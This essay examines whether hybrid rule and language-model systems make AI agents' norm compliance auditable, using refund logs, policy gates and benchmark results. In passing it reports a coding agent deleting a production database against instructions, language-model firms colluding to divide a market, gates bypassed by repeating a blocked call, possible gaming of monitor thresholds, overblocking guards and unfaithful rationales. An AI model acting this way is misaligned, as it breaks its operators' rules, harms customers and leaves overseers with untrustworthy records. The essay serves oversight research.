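# Do hybrid rule and language-model systems deliver norm compliance that can be audited?

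## What is claimed for written rules and their audit trails

In a hybrid rule and language-model system, a language model and a layer of explicit rules jointly produce a decision. The language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, handles input in ordinary language, such as a complaint or a doctor's letter. The rule layer stores norms in a formal language and applies them by a fixed procedure. A norm is a statement that an action is obligatory, forbidden or permitted under stated conditions. Examples include speed limits and company rules about who may sign for what.

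Hybrid systems attract interest because language models can now use tools to query databases, send messages and make payments, as well as write. A company that gives a language-model agent access to its money wants the agent to follow the company's rules, and a regulator, an auditor or an angry customer may later want to know whether it did. Designers of hybrid systems say the rule layer can both restrain the agent and record which rule applied to each decision.

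A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to determine whether it complied and who was responsible. Auditability differs from compliance because an agent can follow every rule without leaving evidence that it did. An agent can also break a rule and leave a complete record of the breach.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than language models. Researchers on multi-agent systems (populations of programs that act independently and interact) needed a way to keep them in order. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the "social laws" that Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed in 1995, which are constraints that a designer sets in advance to prevent coordination failures while leaving each agent otherwise free to act. The study of normative multi-agent systems grew out of this work. *Introduction to Normative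 Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) defined the field as the intersection of normative systems and multi-agent systems. Its basic approach was to represent each norm explicitly in the software, so that a program could look it up, compare it with an action and amend it.

An electronic institution fixes the roles that agents may take, the messages they may send and the order in which things happen, without access to the agents' internal workings. ISLANDER was a tool for specifying such institutions. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) describes its key feature as making it impossible for agents to violate the norms. Another tool, AMELI, ran institutions as live services.

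Norms can be imposed by regimentation, which makes the forbidden act impossible, or by enforcement, which leaves the act possible but watches for it and attaches a penalty. Boella, Grossi and van der Torre (2008), in *NMAS TUTORIAL EASSS08*, quote a 2005 definition that allows for disobedience, because agents decide for themselves whether to follow the norms. Such agents have to be monitored. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) describes the usual solution, a component called the normative organisation that continuously monitors what the agents do. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) points out that the proposals it reviews had assumed monitors that see everything.

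That worry also applies to language models. A further worry is that a shop's customers write whatever they like, so software can't compare their messages with its rules directly, as it could in an electronic institution that admitted only certain messages.

### One refund, from norm to log

In a hypothetical online shop, an agent handles complaints under the norm that it must not refund more than €200 unless the item is defective or a manager has approved. A customer writes that her €260 coffee grinder makes a terrible noise and that she wants her money back, and the agent proposes to refund the €260. This case is close to commercial practice. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post about the rule layer that Amazon's cloud business sells for agents, opens with a retailer's agent that might refund more than it should.

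The rule layer cannot use the norm as an English sentence. Someone first has to translate it into logic or code that a machine can evaluate, a step known as formalization. The translation uses predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions such as "the item is defective":

    forbidden  =  amount > 200  AND  NOT defective  AND  NOT approved

Some rule engines, AWS's among them, start from the opposite end and refuse whatever no rule permits. By elementary logic the same norm then becomes three permissions, any one of which is enough:

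    R1  permit refund if amount <= 200
    R2  permit refund if defective
    R3  permit refund if approved

"Permit" means only that this norm does not stand in the way. Whether the shop owes the customer her money is another matter.

The next step is to establish the facts. The order database records the amount, and a second database records managers' approvals. Neither records whether this grinder is broken, so the language model decides that from the customer's message. "Defective" is therefore a model-judged fact, meaning a predicate whose value the model supplies from text or other unstructured evidence. In this case, the model classifies the grinder as defective.

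The rule layer now evaluates the three permissions. R1 fails because €260 is too much, and R3 fails because no manager has approved. The condition of R2 holds, so its conclusion applies, an event called a rule firing. The payment goes out and the system adds an entry to its log, the stored record of actions, facts, rule firings and verdicts:

| Field | Value | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 48113-07 | rule layer |
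| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:32:07 | rule layer |
| Rule set | refunds, revision 12 | rule layer |
| Proposed action | refund €260 on order 48113 | agent |
| amount > 200 | yes | order database |
| approved | no | approvals database |
| defective | yes | language model, from the message of 14:31 |
| Rule fired | R2 | rule layer |
| Verdict | permit | rule layer |
| Outcome | €260 paid | payment service |

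The entry is invented, but most of its fields are standard. *Decision Logs*, part of the documentation for the open-source rule engine Open Policy Agent, lists an identifier for each decision, the revision of the rules, the input, the result, a timestamp and, where rules have identifiers, the identifiers of those that evaluated successfully. The right-hand column and the outcome are additions. Open Policy Agent stores the input as the caller provided it, with no separate field for the source of each fact, and it logs the decision but not whether the payment was made.

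An auditor can recompute most of these rows or compare them with some other record, but not the row for "defective". It would look the same whether a part had snapped inside the grinder or the customer merely found it louder than she had hoped. The row does show that a model made that judgment, but the shop's message to her, "We approved your refund because the grinder is defective", leaves this out. Turning a rule engine's verdict into the sentence a person reads is called narration.

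### Gates, advice and prompts

The value of a log entry depends on how the rules connect to the agent. In one design, the rule layer is a gate that can block an action before it takes effect. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026), a separate component intercepts the agent's tool call, the rule engine evaluates it, and the system logs the decision. If a rule requires approval, the system asks for it. The agent gets an error if the call is denied or approval is refused. Otherwise the tool runs, and the system logs the outcome in a second entry. The same input under the same rules always gives the same decision.

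*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) is stricter about what may enter a gate, accepting facts only from tool results and what the user has written, never from the model's own claims. The shop's exception for defective items would be hard to reconcile with that restriction, because "defective" is a claim made by the model.

A rule layer can also merely advise, evaluating the same action and producing the same kind of verdict while something or somebody else decides. AWS lets an operator set any rule to LOG_ONLY mode, in which the engine evaluates the rule and reports the result but doesn't use it in the enforced decision. A log can therefore contain a correct "deny" for a refund that the shop then paid, so anyone reading the log needs to know which mode the rule was in.

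Some arrangements are intermediate. In *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts plans for responding to computer break-ins, a rule engine corrects the drafts, for instance by removing steps that lack approval, and a human analyst remains in charge of the action. The institution that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built is closer to traditional enforcement. It leaves the agents' proposals unchanged and responds to evidence of a violation with a warning, then a fine, then suspension.

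In the remaining design, the rules are text in the model's prompt, the instructions the model receives along with its task. Yu and colleagues say companies deploy such agents this way, with the operator showing the model the policy and leaving compliance to the model's reasoning. The design has no rule layer, so it is not strictly a hybrid system, and no rule ever fires. Barbieri and colleagues rejected it because it leaves no repeatable audit trail and its effect can change when the provider updates the model. They also rejected using a second language model as judge, since someone would then have to audit the judge's verdicts.

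A prompt-only agent can still write "Refund permitted under the defective-item exception" in a case file. To a hurried reader, that looks much like the entry for the grinder, but the model generated it without following a fixed procedure.

### The claim, and the five propositions inside it

Advocates of the hybrid approach often call it "neuro-symbolic", meaning that it combines neural networks with explicit logic. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, writing that a detailed log of the reasoning turns the black box into a glass box and lets auditors reconstruct exactly which rules or inferences contributed to an outcome. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, argue for "compliance-by-construction", in which a formal model of the work process determines which steps the agent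 can take at any moment, so that skipped steps, missing approvals and wrong sequences become impossible instead of merely detectable.

In *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS promises customers a log of every enforcement decision that their security and compliance teams can audit. AWS also says that auditors without a technical background can understand the rules.

Part of this is correct. Anyone who has revision 12 of the refund rules and the three recorded facts can replay the decision, running the facts through the rules again to see whether the same verdict follows. A prompt-only agent offers no comparable check. But replay starts from the recorded facts, so it would return "permit" for the grinder even if the grinder were in perfect order.

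Advocates of hybrid systems acknowledge limits to what these systems can guarantee. Rombach and colleagues say that their architecture guarantees structural compliance but not the correctness of individual judgments. In the pipelines that Guo and colleagues survey, the neural component that turns raw input into symbols remains opaque even when the subsequent reasoning is clear. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents another rule layer for agents' tools, concedes that a wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact can still produce an incorrect decision.

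So "the log shows that the agent complied, and why" is several statements at once. For the grinder, five things have to be true.

1. The rule layer covered the norm and the action. Suppose the agent has another tool that issues store vouchers, and nobody routed that tool through the gate. A €260 voucher then never meets R1, R2 or R3, and the log shows no violation because it shows nothing. AWS's wording is careful here: enforcement applies to the tool traffic that passes through its gateway.

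2. The facts were true. AWS separates a customer's status, which comes from a signed identity token that the model cannot tamper with, from the inputs that the model itself fills in. A rule can confine those inputs to allowed values. It cannot tell whether an allowed value is also a true one.

3. The formal program expressed the norm. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the company's policy language, has a small slip of this kind. The requirement in words limits refunds to "$500 or less", while the rule printed beneath it permits amounts below 500. A refund of exactly $500 satisfies the norm and the program refuses it. Every log entry about that refusal would be accurate.

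4. The log is complete and unaltered. Operators of Open Policy Agent can erase or overwrite fields before an entry leaves the machine, filter out whole classes of decisions, and cap the number of entries per second, beyond which the engine discards them. There are good reasons for all of this (passwords should not sit in logs). An erased field at least leaves a note in its entry. A discarded decision has no entry to hold a note.

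5. The recorded rule explains the behaviour. R2 fired, and the customer got her money. It does not yet follow that the agent refunded her because the grinder was defective.

Any one of these can fail while the other four hold, and different people are usually responsible for each failure. If a tool was left uncovered, responsibility falls to whoever connected the agent to the shop's systems. If a "less than" is misplaced, it falls to whoever wrote or approved the rule. If the model wrongly reports "defective", the question is who decided to let a model judge that point. A log entry that records only R2 and "permit" doesn't show which of these failures occurred, which makes it less useful for assigning responsibility, one of the promised benefits of logs.

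### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

The last proposition depends on the difference between a plausible explanation, which sounds right to the person who reads it, and a faithful one, which gives the actual cause of the behaviour. Suppose the customer had also threatened to post a bad review, and the model tends to call things defective when customers threaten it. "I approved the refund because the grinder is defective" would still sound reasonable, but it would leave out the cause. One could check by giving the model the same message without the threat. If its judgment changed, the explanation was unfaithful, or at least incomplete.

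Guo and colleagues describe a "fidelity gap" in the common methods for explaining neural networks, which fit a simpler model to the network's behaviour after the fact and may miss its actual logic. They propose producing the reasoning steps as a by-product of the computation itself. Rombach and colleagues likewise call the trace of a symbolic process "faithful by construction" and describe a language model's rationale as a reconstruction that may not match what happened inside the model.

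This seems right for the rule layer's own verdict. The gate opened because R2 fired, and the log records that. But the refund also needed a model to propose it and a model to judge the grinder defective, and the firing of R2 explains neither. Similarly, the rule traces of early expert systems showed which rule had fired but not why anyone had written it. Rombach and colleagues say an auditor needs to know why a step happened when it did, what evidence the agent considered and how it reached its judgment, and whether the formal constraints held. The grinder's entry covers the step and the constraints well, but for the judgment it records only the time of a message and the word "yes". They suggest that audit records mark which parts the structure guarantees and which are the model's best effort. In this entry, that would put a warning on the row for "defective".

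## Which norms and actions the rule layer covers, and whether behaviour improves

A warning on the row for "defective" helps an auditor only if the row exists, which requires that somebody has formalized the norm and that the action passes through the gate. Both are usually harder than they looked in the coffee grinder example.

### Norms that a program can check

In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) sorts policies by how precisely people can state them and how firmly a mechanism can enforce them. A list of forbidden words is strict, and a program can enforce it every time. "Prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy, so a trained classifier usually enforces it and will sometimes be wrong. Laws such as the EU's data protection regulation are even harder to enforce by machine, because people must first break them into smaller requirements.

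Baracaldo worries most about strict norms with soft enforcement. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. The norm needed no interpretation, and ordinary access control could have enforced it, but the only safeguard was an instruction to the model. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement.

Many customer-service norms can be stated precisely but are still hard to check. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, split the airline policy of τ²-bench into 43 requirements. τ²-bench is a public benchmark in which language-model agents serve simulated customers under a written rulebook. They found that a program could check 14 of the requirements, such as "At most five passengers per reservation", from the arguments of the tool call, meaning the values the agent fills in, such as an amount or a date. The other 29 depended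 on earlier events, such as whether the agent had offered insurance or whether the customer had said yes to a full list of the booking details.

A guard given only the call cannot check 29 of the policy's 43 requirements, or about two-thirds. In the catalogue that Kang and colleagues print, ten of those 29 need only an earlier database lookup, which a rule engine can make itself. A rule layer with database access could therefore check 24 of the 43 requirements. The other 19 depend on the conversation, and four of them also need a database lookup.

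*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers, extended the count to the benchmark's retail policy. It found that none of the policy's 28 requirements could be checked from arguments alone, although 14 needed only a lookup. The airline and retail results differ because the airline's booking tool receives the whole reservation as arguments, while the retail tools receive little more than an order number and the values needed for the checks stay in the database.

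More computation cannot rescue a guard that lacks the conversation. Suppose an agent proposes the same booking after two different conversations, and the customer confirmed in only one of them. A guard that sees only the call must answer the same way both times, so it is wrong once. Kang and colleagues put this in general form. Let p be the probability that a call complies, given everything that came before it. The smallest average squared error that any call-only guard can achieve is

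    E[ p(1 − p) ]  +  E[ Var(p | call) ]

The left-hand term is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the full history. The right-hand term measures how much p varies among histories that end in the same call, and it is zero only if the history makes no difference to p.

A shop can extend what the rule layer covers by redesigning the conversation. If customers have to press a "Confirm €260" button, their confirmation is recorded in a database, where the rule layer can read it. Electronic institutions worked this way when they accepted only certain messages. This approach can't settle every question, because a button labelled "defective" would record only the customer's claim, which the shop already knew about, and not whether the item is defective.

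### Actions that reach the gate

PolicyGuard, the system Kang and colleagues built, intercepts only tool calls that change something, such as booking, cancelling or issuing a compensation certificate. It doesn't check lookups or promises made to customers. An agent can therefore tell a customer that a refund is on its way without calling any tool or triggering a check. In the online shop, such a message might well commit the company to paying, but the rule layer's log would not record it.

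The gap is widest in the benchmark's telecom cases, where the repairs happen on the customer's own phone. The agent tells the customer to switch off airplane mode, waits for a report, checks again and moves on to the next possible cause. The policy sets the order of these steps, and an agent can finish a whole case without making a tool call that changes anything. In their follow-up, Kang and colleagues count 27 of the 50 telecom requirements as concerning the order of steps, compared with two of 43 for the airline and one of 28 for retail.

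They also prove when a gate can guarantee that an agent follows a procedure. They treat a conversation as a sequence of events, and the policy defines which complete sequences comply. A partial sequence is valid if some continuation of it would comply. A first deviation is an agent's step that turns a valid sequence into an invalid one. An ideal gate, which never errs and whose refusals always bind, keeps every conversation valid if and only if it runs before every possible first deviation. The gate blocks the step whenever it runs, but without it the step can happen, and no later event makes the sequence valid again.

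A gate on payments guarantees that the agent followed the procedure only if the first step that can break the procedure is always a payment. The gate can return "permit" at the end of a conversation even if the agent broke the procedure ten messages earlier.

### A second language model as the checker

In PolicyGuard, Kang, Yu and Hwang fill the gap with a second language model, the verifier. When the agent proposes a change, the verifier receives the proposed call, the conversation, the policy text and a checklist for that tool, which another model generated from the policy. It marks each requirement "met" or "not met" and then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it also tells the agent what is missing.

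They ran 50 airline tasks four times each and counted a task as a success only if the agent got it right all four times. The correct behaviour was to refuse in 24 tasks and to act in the other 26. The verifier was the same model as the agent. They used ToolGuard, an earlier system that compiles a policy into Python checks, for comparison.

| Agent | No check | ToolGuard (code) | PolicyGuard (second model) |
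|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The middle column shows that the code-based guards helped one agent and harmed the other two, so hard rules do not always improve an agent. Kang and colleagues attribute the harm to overblocking, since the guards stopped between 71% and 79% of attempted changes. Of the 26 tasks that required action, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 13 without any checks and five with the guards in place. Kang and colleagues built the rival system, so their results call for some caution, but the pattern is plausible for checks that have no access to the conversation.

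PolicyGuard's gain came almost entirely from refusals. With it, all three agents refused correctly in all 24 tasks that called for a refusal. On tasks that required action, the agents' success counts barely changed (5 to 5, 13 to 15 and 6 to 6). The overall gain, pooled over the agents, is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). In retail and telecom, the gain was one task out of 114 in each.

Two further tests show where the gain came from. With a version of the verifier that used only the policy text, 26% of runs that required action succeeded. After the researchers removed its access to the conversation, none of the 104 runs that required action succeeded. GPT 5.4's score rose from 46% to 50% when it reviewed its own proposed calls with the same policy and checklist, compared with 58% when a separate verifier reviewed them.

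PolicyGuide, the later system, addresses the order of steps. A language model compiles the policy in advance into a graph whose nodes are steps and whose edges are permitted next steps. At run time, before each reply to the customer, a verifier reads the conversation, works out where the case is in the graph, and tells the agent what to do next. Ordinary code stores the position. With GPT 5.4 in both roles, Kang and colleagues found that the all-four success rate rose from 19% to 61% in telecom and from 46% to 62% in airline. In retail, where the policy contains almost no ordered steps, it went from 60% to 61%, a difference that could be due to chance.

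This is decent evidence that an explicit structure helps, even when a language model judges every node. On a 40-task telecom subset, the verifier reached 67.5% with the graph and 35% with the plain policy text. Putting the graph in the agent's prompt without tracking progress produced no gain on the tasks that required action, and in retail the rate on those tasks fell from 56% to 31%. With tracking, conversations took more than five times as long.

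The most useful result for an auditor is that many conversations scored as successes broke the required procedure. Ordinary scoring is based on the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer. To check procedure, two of the researchers separately listed, in order, the steps each telecom task required, then reconciled their lists and applied them to the recorded conversations. Among the conversations that ordinary scoring had counted as successes, the share that followed every required step was 35% without a verifier, 24% with PolicyGuard and 63% with PolicyGuide.

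### What this does to a rule-based audit trail

A language model generated every part of a PolicyGuard record that reports compliance, both the mark against each named requirement and the final verdict, although the record looks a lot like a list of rule firings. Barbieri and colleagues' objection to using a model as judge, that somebody must then audit the judge, therefore applies in full.

In the main version of PolicyGuard, an auditor cannot recompute the verdict from the checklist marks, because the verifier's instructions describe the checklist as a guide and one unmet requirement does not force a block. A record can therefore show "not met" next to "pass" without any malfunction. Kang and colleagues also tested a strict version in which any unmet requirement forced a block. This would allow an auditor to recompute the verdict, but the strict version performed worse. It blocked 60% of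 attempted changes instead of 44%, and GPT 5.4's success on tasks that required action, counted trial by trial, dropped from 44% to 29%. The strict version also lacked the policy text, so strictness may not explain the whole drop.

The checklist departs from the policy in places. The researchers compared the two by hand and found that the checklist included 34 of the policy's 43 requirements exactly and eight in part, and omitted one. The verifier also made mistakes. It accepted an agent's unsupported claim that a flight existed, and it rejected a customer's "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the answer was not literally "yes".

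Kang and colleagues describe a system called PCAS whose published airline policy searches messages for listed words. Anyone can rerun the search and get the same answer, but the norm requires the customer's agreement, and the search only checks whether the message contains "yes". It would miss a customer who agrees by writing "sure, go for it".

PolicyGuide lets an auditor recompute more, because code stores the position in the graph and rejects steps and tools that the graph does not contain. A model still judges whether a step's condition holds. The gate removes only the first unauthorised change after a customer's message, then sends the agent a correction and stays off until the customer writes again. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get the change through by immediately repeating the call, so an auditor cannot conclude from a recorded intervention that the action never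 happened.

The second model may still be the best check available for "the user explicitly confirmed", and the refusal results are strong. But the record it leaves is one model's assessment of another, so it needs the same warning as the row for "defective", next to the passage of conversation the verifier relied on.

### When the facts are settled and the logic is hard

The case for a rule engine is stronger where nobody disputes the facts and the difficulty lies in combining them. Suppose the shop's full norm were that refunds above €200 are refused unless the item is defective, and refused even then if the customer has opened the casing. Legislation and insurance policies contain many such chains of exceptions.

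In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested eight language models on 225 scenarios from four areas, though not every model on every area. The areas were two real requirements of UK immigration law, an invented statute on certifying spacecraft, and an invented construction insurance policy modelled on clauses from the London market. They compared the models with a system in which a language model drafts formal rules from the source text in advance, and a constraint solver (a program that works out what follows from a set of logical conditions) applies them to each case. They have a stake in the outcome because their company, Aethis, is deploying the rule engine they describe in a UK immigration pilot, where it prepares assessments for solicitors.

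The engine agreed with the answer key in all 225 scenarios, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the key consists of formal rules. Simpson and colleagues call the agreement a consequence of deterministic execution. The models' errors are more informative. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right, an error rate of about 10%. In every error, the model rejected an applicant who qualified. The researchers ran each of the seven failed scenarios ten more times, and the model was wrong all 70 times.

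Prompting the model to consider each exemption separately cut the wrongful rejections from seven to four but introduced 20 wrongful approvals, so accuracy fell to 65%. On simpler rules, with alternative routes but no nested exceptions, frontier models got all 43 English-language scenarios right.

Most of the errors had disappeared when the researchers repeated the tests in April. Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on the spacecraft scenarios was 1.5%, and GPT-5.4's accuracy on construction insurance had risen from 96.6% to 100% with the same prompt. Neither model's version number had changed. On a later set of 20 harder insurance cases, the engine and one configuration of GPT-5.4 got every case right, while three other model configurations each missed the same case.

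Simpson and colleagues treat this instability as the central problem, since a company that measured a model's accuracy in March could not rely on the figure in April. That is fair, but the same data weaken the claim that language models cannot follow nested exceptions. The remaining argument for the engine is control, because its behaviour changes only when somebody changes the rules, while the model's can change without the company's knowledge.

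Their outside test is stronger evidence because other people wrote the questions and answers. On 949 cases from nine tasks in LegalBench, an existing legal benchmark, the engine was significantly more accurate than each of three frontier models. Its lead over the Anthropic models reached 41 percentage points on tasks with rules that have several parts. Larger leads over GPT-5.4 came mainly from that model's sensitivity to prompt format. The researchers chose the nine tasks themselves, including some chosen because they fitted the failure being studied.

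An auditor can trace a verdict to the rules more reliably than the rules to the statute. The solver applies a numbered version of the rules, so an auditor can replay the verdict. The link from rules to statute depends on a language model's draft and on test cases that domain experts approved. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty has moved to this second link rather than disappeared. It is better there, because experts can examine one set of rules before thousands of decisions depend on it.

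*ToolGuardian*, which covers the security of agents' tools, compares rules with a model more fairly by giving both the same structured facts. It tests three ways of reaching a verdict: logical rules written in answer set programming (a language in which the author states conditions and a solver derives the conclusions), hand-written risk scores, and a language model that reads the facts and the policy. All three gave the correct verdict in all 20 scenarios, some of which combined individually harmless steps into a harmful sequence. Accuracy was therefore no reason to prefer the rules, but 20 scenarios are too few to settle much, since a judge with a 10% error rate would get them all right about one time in eight. Performance fell substantially when the researchers removed the rules about combinations of steps, so someone had to anticipate those combinations.

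*ToolGuardian* also used the logical rules to vet 16 tools before admitting them, eight harmless and eight with hidden malicious behaviour. The best configuration reached 88% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.86 for the verdict "deny" (F1 combines the share of malicious tools caught with the share of denials that were right). If every verdict was either admit or deny, the rules must have blocked six of the malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. For the two malicious tools that were admitted, a log would show the rules correctly applied to facts that did not reveal the danger.

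### Fining firms that divide a market

All these systems check an action before it takes effect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead tested penalties on agents that had a reason to break the rule.

Two firms, each run by a language model, sell the same two products over many rounds. In each round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. The price of each product falls as its total quantity Q rises, following Cournot's 1838 model of competition, P = α − Q/β. The firms cannot message each other, but they see the market's recent history and keep notes between rounds. The profitable way to collude is to divide the market, with each firm leaving one product to the other.

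Some specialisation is innocent, because each firm makes one product more cheaply. With the figures from the 2024 study by Lin and colleagues that the experiment set out to replicate (α = 100, β = 2, unit costs of 40 and 50), two firms that compete without any coordination would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other. The researchers therefore measured how far concentration and specialisation exceeded this competitive benchmark:

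    concentration of a product   =  sum of squared market shares
    specialisation of a firm     =  standard deviation / mean of its quantities
    excess                       =  (observed − benchmark) / benchmark

They converted the excesses into tiers from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). Specialisation above 2.5 times the benchmark is enough for tier 4.

The governed version of the market works as follows.

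1. Before the first round the system publishes a manifest, a file that lists the states a firm can be in (active, warned, fined, suspended, and a short rehabilitation state), the permitted moves between them and the penalties. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 100%.
2. Each firm reads a notice about its status and chooses its quantities.
3. The Oracle, which is ordinary threshold code with no language model in it, searches the public market data for four patterns: firms changing output in step, quantities that stay too similar for too long, dominance of one product, and specialisation. If the data cross the thresholds, it opens a case.
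4. A program inside the manifest selects a response, and the Controller carries it out if the manifest permits that move from the firm's current state.
5. The Controller adds the case, the evidence and the sanction to a log that allows additions only. Each entry carries a cryptographic fingerprint of the manifest in force.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this with a market without governance and with one whose prompt prohibited collusion and market division and warned that someone might be monitoring. Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

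| | No governance | Prohibition in the prompt | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |

The governance graph lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The prohibition had no reliable effect. With it, Grok-4 Fast colluded less (3.2 to 2.4), but GPT-5 Mini colluded more (2.9 to 3.6). This is discouraging for companies that rely on prompts to make agents follow rules, at least where agents gain from breaking them.

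Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not report how often the Oracle misjudged a firm. They set its thresholds to avoid false accusations and accepted that it would miss some collusion early on. The experiment could hardly have measured an error rate, because the Oracle and the final score use the same two quantities, concentration and specialisation. A firm that learned to stay just below the thresholds would escape the fines and also look less collusive in the results. The researchers mention this kind of gaming as a risk and leave it for later work.

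The coded norm also differs from the written one. The written norm requires a firm to "choose quantities independently", but the warning is triggered by a pattern in the market data. Two firms that never communicate can drift into that pattern as each follows its own profits, and the log will then record a probable violation of a rule about independence. This may be the right policy, because the harm to customers is the same either way and nobody can observe independence directly. But an auditor who reads the rule's name in the log should know that the Oracle tested for the market pattern rather than for independence.

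The experiment does not show whether the fines improved behaviour, because the governed firms also received a notice in every round and the firms under the plain prohibition did not. The governed firms received 427 fines, 303 warnings and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction. Each notice gave the firm's own status and its rival's, listed the kinds of behaviour under watch, and advised the firm to diversify and avoid lasting specialisation. That advice could lower a score that measures specialisation even without fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report no condition with notices and no fines, or with fines and no notices, so the effects of punishment, information and plain instruction cannot be separated. The log probably contributed little by itself, because the firms saw only the notices derived from it. The experiment did not test whether an outsider could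 use the log.

The log clearly shows which evidence led to which case and which case led to which penalty, but it doesn't record the firms' reasons for acting as they did. In one run, a firm controlled by GPT-5 Mini had paid $3,028 in penalties by round 25 and faced a fine of its entire profit, yet it still hadn't had a clean round. It may have misread the notice, stuck to an old plan, or expected dividing the market to become profitable later. The system saves the notes each firm writes to itself between rounds. An investigator would naturally consult them, but they may not faithfully explain the firm's actions.

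## When the language model supplies the facts

The Oracle in the market experiment used public sales data, but the shop's rule layer has no public data showing whether an item is defective. It applies R2 to whatever the language model reports, so a false report leads to a wrong refund and a log entry that shows no error.

### A thousand refund requests

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests for refunds above €200 that no manager has approved, and 100 of them concern defective items. The model detects 95% of the defects, but it also reports a defect in 5% of the items that have none.

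| | Model reports "defective" | Model reports "not defective" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item is defective | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Item is sound | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The rule layer allows 140 refunds, and 45 of them (32%) break the norm. At €260 each, those 45 refunds cost the shop €11,700. The layer also refuses refunds to five customers with defective items. They have a grievance, but refusing them doesn't break this norm, which only limits refunds.

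The model is right about 950 of the 1,000 items, so its accuracy is 95%. Almost a third of the refunds are wrong all the same, because sound items outnumber defective ones nine to one. Let π be the share of items that are defective, s the share of defects the model detects, and f the share of sound items it wrongly reports as defective. Then

    share of refunds that break the norm  =  (1 − π)f / [ πs + (1 − π)f ]

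The share would fall to 5% if half the items were defective and rise to 84% if one in a hundred were. To reach 5% with the original mix, the shop would need a model that wrongly reports a defect in only about 0.6% of sound items. The rate f is also unlikely to stay fixed, since customers who learn which words lead the model to report a defect will use them.

An auditor who replays all 1,000 decisions gets the recorded verdict every time. The log entries for the 45 wrong refunds have the same fields and values as those for the 95 correct ones. An auditor who knows s and f can still work out how many refunds were wrong, because 140 = 0.95D + 0.05(1,000 − D) gives D = 100 defective items and therefore 45 wrong refunds. But the auditor can't tell from the log which 45 were wrong, or work out s and f, because measuring them means comparing the model's reports with the actual condition of the items.

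### A system that keeps every extracted fact

The error rates above are invented. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) reports measured ones for a system designed for decisions that people must be able to audit. The system uses OWL 2, a web standard for defining the classes and relations in a subject area, and SWRL, a language for writing rules about them.

An expert writes the definitions and the rule. A language model picks out the relevant items in a text, such as a statement and the legal issue it bears on. It then marks each listed property true or false and gives a justification that cites the text. A reasoner, a program that derives logical consequences, applies the rule to the marks. The system keeps every mark, so a reviewer can, for example, retrieve all the statements that the model marked as made out of court.

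One of the three test tasks concerned hearsay, which US evidence law defines as an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove the truth of what the statement asserts. A witness's testimony that Susan told her Tom was in town is hearsay if it is offered to prove that Tom was in town. But testimony that Arthur told Bill in English about his suspicions of Mary is not hearsay if it is offered to prove that Arthur knew English, because the truth of what he said about Mary doesn't matter for that purpose. The rule requires five conditions to hold together, and the last is that the statement is offered to prove what it asserts.

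The other tasks were to decide whether a scientific abstract describes applying a given method to a given problem, and whether a claim about who may join a clinical trial follows from the trial's criteria. Sadowski and Chudziak ran eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 94 cases per task. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Task | Model answers directly after a few examples | Model extracts facts, then decides | Model extracts facts, reasoner decides |
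|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | 73.2% | 75.2% | 75.9% |
| Method applied to problem | 81.7% | 80.4% | 88.9% |
| Trial eligibility | 70.8% | 54.5% | 74.4% |

Across the three tasks, the full system averaged an accuracy of 80.0% and an F1 of 79.8%, compared with an F1 of 75.2% for direct answers. Because the reasoner is deterministic, replaying any decision would give the same result, including for the one in five that were wrong. If the rule states the test correctly, those errors must come from the extracted facts.

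On hearsay, using the reasoner raised scores by less than a point compared with letting the models draw the conclusion themselves. Sadowski and Chudziak conclude that checking the logic can't make up for extraction errors when extraction is the hard part. The hard legal question in hearsay is why a party offers the statement, and the formal rule represents that question as a single predicate, which the model has to judge. Scores depended far more on the model than on the reasoner, ranging from 58.3% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 86.4% for GPT-5 Mini.

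On trial eligibility, where the gain was 20 points, the rule does very little. It classifies a claim as following from the criteria if the model has marked it as following from the criteria. The reasoner presumably helped by making the final answer match the model's own mark. But an auditor would find the verdict recorded twice, with no separate facts to support it. Designers of other rule layers can make the same mistake by using a predicate such as "refund is justified", which is itself the verdict.

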